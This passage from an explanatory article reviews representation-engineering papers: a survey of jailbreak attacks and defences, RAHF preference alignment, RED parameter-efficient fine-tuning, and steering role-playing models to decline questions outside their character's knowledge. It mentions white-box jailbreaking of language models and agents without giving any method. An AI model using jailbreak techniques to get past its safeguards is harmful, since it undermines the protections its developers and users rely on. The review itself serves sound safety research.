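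Surveys of jailbreaking sort methods by the access they require. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 116 attacks and 63 defences. Li's attack would count as "white-box" in its scheme, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model. The survey mainly considers attackers without that access. It also covers AI agents, whose plans, memory and use of tools can become unsafe even when the final answer looks harmless. Li's experiments cover only single answers to single prompts.

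Mia and colleagues also ask which older findings still hold, since recent models resist plain harmful requests better than the models used to develop many attacks and defences. They recommend judging a defence by how much protection it adds beyond the model's own training, and by how much it increases over-refusal, reduces usefulness and slows the model. Li's February 2024 preprint comes closer to that standard on over-refusal than the published version does.

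## Joint work on changing models through their representations, 2023 to 2025

In three other papers from the same period, Li's group altered representations to make models more helpful, to adapt them efficiently to new tasks, and to stop models playing fictional characters from answering questions the characters should know nothing about. Wenhao Liu and Xiaohua Wang jointly led the paper on helpfulness, Muling Wu led the one on adaptation, and Liu led the one on fictional characters. Li is a middle author on all three, which is not enough to credit their ideas to him personally.

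The first two papers change the model through training, which affects every answer it gives. The third steers the model by adding a vector at run time. An engineer can switch the vector off or replace it when the model plays a different character.

### RAHF and human preferences

Developers often align chatbots with people's preferences through **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will like. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

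Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, object that this process is complicated, unstable and resource-intensive. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler because it needs no reward model. It trains the chatbot to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher relative probability. But they argue that methods of this kind suffer more from mislabelled or dull examples, because the chatbot learns from the examples directly. They propose RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback) to avoid both problems.

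RAHF starts by teaching a model the difference between good and bad answers. One version, RAHF-SCIT, trains a single model to give preferred answers when told that it is a "good, respectful and honest assistant" and dispreferred ones when told the opposite. The other, RAHF-Dual, fine-tunes one model on the preferred answers and another on the dispreferred ones.

They then process the same question and answer under both conditions and subtract one set of representations from the other. Because the answer's wording is identical, the difference should reflect the contrast between good and bad behaviour rather than the text.

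Finally, they build this difference into the chatbot with **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation), a common low-cost method that freezes a model's original parameters, or weights, and trains a small add-on to them. Training minimises the distance

$$\left\lVert A_{\text{LoRA}} - \left(A_{\text{base}} + \alpha v\right)\right\rVert$$

Here *A*<sub>base</sub> is the chatbot's original representation at a layer, *A*<sub>LoRA</sub> is its representation with the add-on, *v* is the difference between the good and bad conditions, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The add-on learns to produce the shift itself, so nobody has to calculate *v* when the chatbot is in use.

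The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also shows the share of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, and GPT-4's marks out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. HIR is an earlier method that turns feedback into instructions.

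| Method | Six-test average | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 55.94 | 73.48% | 4.77 |
| HIR | 55.39 | 61.81% | 4.54 |
| RLHF with PPO | 56.22 | 44.69% | 4.78 |
| DPO | 56.50 | 83.68% | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 56.58 | 86.98% | 5.74 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 57.27 | 87.44% | 5.51 |

RAHF's lead over RLHF looks very large, but the RLHF model did far worse on AlpacaEval than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. This RLHF run most likely went badly, which is consistent with the paper's criticism of RLHF as unstable. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how RAHF would perform against well-executed RLHF.

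DPO is the more useful comparison. Human judges preferred RAHF-SCIT's answers to DPO's in 41% of cases and DPO's in 21%, with the rest tied. RAHF-Dual also beat DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench when the researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B. RAHF's advantage over DPO is fairly consistent, although RAHF-SCIT scored lower on MT-Bench.

The preference training in the first step seems to matter. An earlier method by Zou and colleagues, which extracts the difference without that step, scored only 4.41 on MT-Bench.

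RAHF also needs careful tuning, which weakens the case for using it instead of RLHF. The researchers set *α* to 5. At 1 or 10, RAHF-SCIT's AlpacaEval score fell to about 70% or below, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Moving the intervention from the middle layers to later ones reduced RAHF-Dual's score from 86.98% to 26.93%. The full method also requires more training than its last step alone, because the researchers must first fine-tune one or two other models.

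On safety, the paper reports that RAHF-SCIT classified statements in the ToxiGen dataset as harmful or benign with 67.45% accuracy, compared with 59.26% for DPO and 50.85% for RAHF-Dual. A model can recognise a harmful statement and still be willing to write one, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a dangerous request.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and that the LoRA add-on makes the final model slightly larger. They would prefer to build the difference directly into the original model. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) also describe fine-tuning as unstable and computationally demanding but, unlike Liu and colleagues, avoid it by editing representations while the model runs.

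### RED and cheaper fine-tuning

RED, short for representation editing, is a general way to adapt a model to a task, and the task need not involve safety or preferences. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, freeze the model's weights and train only two lists of numbers for each layer. One list rescales the representation and the other shifts it:

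$$h_2 = l_{\text{scaling}} \odot h_1 + l_{\text{bias}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a representation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training produces the scaling (1.1, 0.5, 1) and the bias (0, 0.2, −0.3). Scaling gives (2.2, −0.5, 0.5), and adding the bias gives (2.2, −0.3, 0.2). Before training, every scaling value is 1 and every bias value is 0, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged.

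For the smallest Llama 2 model, RED trains two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 262,144 numbers in all. Full fine-tuning changes about 6.74 billion, roughly 25,700 times as many.

LoRA falls in between. It represents the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, as the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by *r* and the other *r* by 4,096. With a rank *r* of 16 and two weight matrices adapted in each layer, LoRA trains 8.39 million numbers, 32 times as many as RED.

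That factor of 32 depends on LoRA's rank. At rank 1, LoRA would train only twice as many numbers as RED. On GPT-2, RED scored slightly better than rank-1 LoRA on three of five measures of text quality, tied on one and scored slightly worse on the other. This result is better evidence for RED's design than the larger ratio, because the two methods differed less in how many numbers they trained. RED users also don't have to choose a rank.

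| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base, language understanding | 85.6 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa large, language understanding | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, similarity to reference texts | 65.95 | 67.43 | 64.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval | 80.93 | 81.48 | 81.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, six-test average | 56.19 | 55.13 | 54.09 |

Wu and colleagues describe RED's results as comparable or superior to those of the other methods. "Comparable" is fair for most of the table, which is impressive given how few parameters RED trains. RED led on AlpacaEval by about two prompts out of 805. It had the lowest average across the six tests, and it scored 11.90 on school mathematics problems, compared with 16.22 for full fine-tuning.

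With RoBERTa base, RED beat LoRA on several tasks with little training data but scored lower on those with the most. Training so few parameters may reduce overfitting on small datasets but limit how much the model can learn from large ones. A larger version of RED, which also edits representations inside the attention mechanism, scored slightly higher than LoRA on the language understanding tests while training about a third as many parameters.

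RED's clearest practical benefit is storage, since a company could keep one copy of a large model and a tiny file for each task. It is less clear that RED saves training time. The researchers trained Llama 2 for ten passes through the data with RED and three with each of the other methods, and every pass still involves running the whole model.

The paper also shows that RED's bias contributes more than its scaling. Across three language understanding tests, RED averaged 82.4, compared with 81.1 without the scaling and 70.0 without the bias. The bias is a fixed vector added at each layer, as in many steering methods, but RED learns the vector from training data instead of calculating it from contrasting prompts.

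Wu and colleagues suggest extending RED to images, speech and video, and to tasks with few examples. RED is difficult to compare with newer methods because the field still lacks common benchmarks, as the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* points out. The survey concludes that representation engineering methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, but need to improve on long answers, reliability and unfamiliar inputs.

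### Role-playing agents that know too much

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) wanted role-playing models to decline questions their character could not answer, without becoming worse at playing the character. For example, a model playing Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings* should not be able to say who murdered Harry Potter's parents, but models often answer such questions because the information is in their training data. Several authors work at Tencent's YouTu Lab.

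They divide the problem requests into four types. Two conflict with the character description in the prompt:

- The question belongs to another fictional world, like the one about Harry Potter.
- The question contradicts a detail of the description. For example, a user asks Gandalf how to become as omnipotent as he is, although the description says that he is not omnipotent.

The other two conflict with what the model learned about the story in training:

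- The question assumes something false, such as that Gandalf used invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders.
- The question concerns an event at which the character was absent, such as Goldberry's farewell to Frodo.

GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers for RoleRef, a dataset of about 33,000 problem requests and 12,000 ordinary questions. GPT-4o also graded the models' replies from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. Only two of these deal directly with recognising a false premise or refusing, and the others cover such things as style and personality, so the scores measure role-play broadly rather than how often the models refuse.

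All the models did worse on questions that conflicted with the story than on questions that conflicted with the description. Even GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 1.99 on questions about another fictional world but 1.38 on questions about events its character had missed.

To find out why, the researchers trained small classifiers called probes to tell from a model's representations whether it should decline a question. The probes did better on questions that conflicted with the description than on those that conflicted with the story. On t-SNE maps, questions that conflicted with the description were also separate from ordinary ones, in what the researchers call a "rejection region". Most questions that conflicted with the story overlapped with ordinary questions in a "direct response region", where the model tends to answer. The maps have the same weakness as those in Li's refusal paper,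 but here the probes provide separate support.

The remedy comes from the August 2024 version of that refusal paper. For each character, the researchers subtract the representations of ordinary questions from those of problem requests and average the differences. They discard the parts that vary too much from one pair to the next. The result is a "rejection direction" for each layer. When a new question arrives, the software measures how closely its representation matches this direction and, if the match exceeds a threshold, adds more of the direction:

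$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda d$$

Here *h* is the representation, *d* is the rejection direction and *λ* is the strength of the push.

The paper defines the direct response region as the area where the match is below the threshold, but the edit applies only above it. Read literally, the method reinforces refusal where the model already shows signs of it and makes no edit on the questions where correction is most needed. An edit at one layer could still affect later layers, but the rule may help explain why scores on the two harder types stayed low.

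The table shows average results for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt in the first column already included an instruction to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge.

| Type of question | Prompt only | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Representation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| Another fictional world | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
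| Contradicts the description | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| False premise about the story | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Event the character missed | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Overall | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.54 |

Editing hardly affected scores on ordinary questions, whereas both kinds of fine-tuning lowered them. This is a strength, and the published refusal paper lacks this check for over-refusal. Qwen2-7B, the weakest model at the start, inflates the average gain on problem requests. It improved by 0.24 overall, while the other three models improved by only 0.04 to 0.08.

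Editing's lead over fine-tuning also depends on the grader. When three other language models graded Llama-3-8B's answers, editing averaged 1.54 and both forms of fine-tuning 1.55. Five human judges, all fans of the novels, gave editing and full fine-tuning 1.57 each and the prompt 1.53. They saw no improvement on events the character had missed.

Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench to check role-play and conversation more generally. On the role-play questions, editing scored higher than both kinds of fine-tuning for all three models tested. For Llama-3-8B, editing scored 8.30 and LoRA scored 7.70. They do not report scores for the unedited models on this test, so the results show that editing did less damage than fine-tuning but not whether it did any.

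The paper says that larger models may respond differently and that the method was tested only on questions about characters' knowledge. The method requires no training, but each new character needs its own set of example questions. The directions may carry over between similar models, since those from Llama-3.1-8B also improved refusal in Llama-3-8B.

Later work supports the concern about fine-tuning. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on role-play data made models much better at refusing high-risk conversations but significantly reduced their general ability as agents. Those refusals mostly concern safety rather than gaps in a character's knowledge, so the report is only indirect evidence for editing as an alternative.

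*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) suggests why a technique developed for harmful requests might work on a model playing Gandalf. Using 213 closely matched sets of four prompts, it finds that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety share a commitment to refuse, which then takes a different form in each. The paper cautions that refusal may work differently in longer conversations, the normal setting for role-play.
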